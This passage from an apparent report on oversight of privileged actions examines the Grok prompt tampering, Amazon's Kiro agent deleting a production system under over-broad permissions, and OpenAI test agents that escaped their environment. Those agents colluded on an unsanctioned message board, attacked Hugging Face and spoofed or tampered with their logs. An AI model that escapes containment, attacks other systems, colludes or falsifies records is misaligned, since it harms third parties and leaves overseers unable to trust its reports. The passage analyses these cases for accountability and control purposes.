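A second approver might not have prevented the accident either. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) reports that Bayer's hazard analyses had failed to identify the dangers of bypassing safeguards during a startup. An approver who relied on those analyses would have found no warning. Bayer mainly lacked a scope, based on a proper analysis, that stated which safeguards staff could bypass, under which conditions, and what would replace them.

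The CSB recommended that Bayer revise its company-wide policy on hazard analyses, train its staff and update the analyses at its plants. Bayer documented several of these steps in July 2011, but updating the analyses at all its US plants would take longer because it reviewed them on a five-year cycle. Operators of AI controllers need a bypass rule like the one in the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, especially for restarts after a software update, when an old bypass may have effects that nobody has examined.

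### The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with each user's message. Changing the prompt can change the answers for all users at once, without retraining.

In May 2025, Grok began to bring up controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this violated its internal policies and that the person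 had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

The employee or intruder evidently had enough access to change the live prompt without a reviewer's consent. Review was thus a rule that people could ignore, and the approval gate failed the rejection test that Jarmak proposes. One person acting alone at night could change the prompt for every user on X who asked Grok a question.

xAI must have had some records, since it could give the time and describe the instruction. It may also have known who was responsible, but Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that it did not disclose this. Outsiders cannot tell whether the log identified an individual, a shared account or nobody. They also have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. A company could use the same explanation for a decision that it later regretted, and only an independent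 investigator with access to the records could rule that out.

xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). It gave this explanation twice in about three months, which suggests that whatever it changed after the first incident was not enough.

After the May incident, xAI began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised additional checks to stop employees from changing them without review. Publication lets outsiders notice a change and object to it, but only if the published prompt is the one Grok uses. An unauthorised change to the live prompt might never reach GitHub, so xAI or an auditor would have to compare the two continually.

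Grok was not a safety-critical system in this use, and the harm came from what people read. The same kind of change would be more dangerous in a power-grid controller that takes written instructions from a prompt, because one sentence could change how it treats every substation.

### Amazon's Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Amazon's engineers use Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, to change software. The Financial Times reported that Kiro caused the December 2025 interruption of Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, what they spend. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper wrote that the interruption lasted 13 hours and was one of at least two in recent months involving Amazon's AI tools. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to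 review their changes.

Amazon rejected the Financial Times report's emphasis on AI coding tools. It acknowledged an "extremely limited" event in one service but blamed misconfigured access controls, and it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* quotes Amazon's argument that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the interruption was confined to one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

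The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* reports two accounts that disagree on how much the AI mattered but largely agree on the permissions. Amazon said an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". In both accounts, the action lacked a narrow scope, and Amazon's later measures imply that it did not require a second approval.

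The agent still matters, even though Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the same system by hand. A permission that is too broad may go unnoticed for years if the engineer who holds it never considers using all of it. An agent that looks for any way to complete its task is more likely to find the part the engineer never used. Amazon recognises this risk in its default settings. It told the Financial Times that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default, according to a repost of the article titled *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

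The public accounts do not show whether Kiro asked for authorisation before this deletion and, if so, what the engineer saw. If the engineer approved a clear request to delete the system, "user error" is a fair description. If the broad role allowed the agent to proceed without asking, or the request was vague, the tool's design is more to blame. Amazon may know from its logs, and it reviews incidents internally in a process called Correction of Error, but outsiders have only Amazon's conclusion.

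Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This adds a second person, which Kiro's own request for authorisation does not, because the engineer who started the agent also answers the request. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If another agent could act as the peer, or if the rule covered only people who log in themselves, an agent could still get access without a second person's approval, which is the gap the December event exposed. Peer review also does not narrow the role, so Amazon would still need to remove the excess permissions.

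### Attributing the actions of about 1,200 agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. No person ordered the attack, so it was not an operator action. The case is still relevant because investigators had to establish which agents did what, partly from records the agents could influence.

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August and also invited outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of them from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted no additional information important to their conclusions.

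The records were detailed enough for investigators to count the agents involved and to distinguish those that joined the attack from those that only had access to an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used the board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages and states that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

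The records' content was less trustworthy. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze's summary states that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The number of fakes they missed is unknown. An agent's own transcript is therefore weak evidence of what it did unless it agrees with a record outside the agent's control, such as a network log or a record kept by the company that received the commands.

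*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered, with the help of an outside record, that its agents were responsible for the attack. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Each company had part of the evidence, and a credential that both could recognise linked the parts. Organisations that let agents act on other people's systems should agree before an incident on whom to contact and which identifiers to exchange.

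Attributing an action to an agent does not identify the person answerable for it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigators studied the agents' behaviour and that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI disclosed this itself, which counts in its favour. But to judge independently who saw the warnings and why the tests continued, the investigators would have needed to examine a longer period and the records of human decisions.

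OpenAI (2026) plans to improve monitoring and alerts, observe the agents' written reasoning more closely, and make its incident response more centralised. It also argues that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the test environment needed at least the same guardrails and a log that the agents could not write to.

### Why six cases say little about frequency

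All six cases became public because of a lawsuit, an accident, a press report or a visible failure. They are not a random sample of operator actions, and no list of such actions exists to draw one from. The cases can show that something is possible, such as a remote change appearing under another person's name, but not how often it happens.

Serious harm may also be more likely to become public when the action that caused it was uncontrolled. Suppose an industry has 10,000 exceptional actions a year, of which 9,000 are governed and 1,000 are uncontrolled, and 1% of each group cause serious harm. That gives 90 governed cases and 10 uncontrolled ones. A good record lets an organisation settle most governed cases internally, so suppose 5% become public. Uncontrolled cases lead to more disputes, so suppose half become public. Newspapers and courts would then see 4.5 governed cases and 5 uncontrolled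 ones in an average year. Uncontrolled actions would account for more than half of the public cases, although they were only a tenth of all exceptional actions and no more likely to cause serious harm.

The bias can also work the other way, because an uncontrolled intervention that leaves no trace may never become a case, and one that prevents an accident gives nobody a reason to investigate. It is also uncertain whether Oldsmar was an attack or a mistake, so a count of either would depend on whose account the person counting believes.

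Horizon is the only one of the six cases with a count of how often people used a privileged role over several years. They used the APPSUP role 2,175 times, but many of those uses may have been proper repairs, and some may have changed nothing. Calculating a rate of misuse would require knowing what each user did, which the logs did not record.
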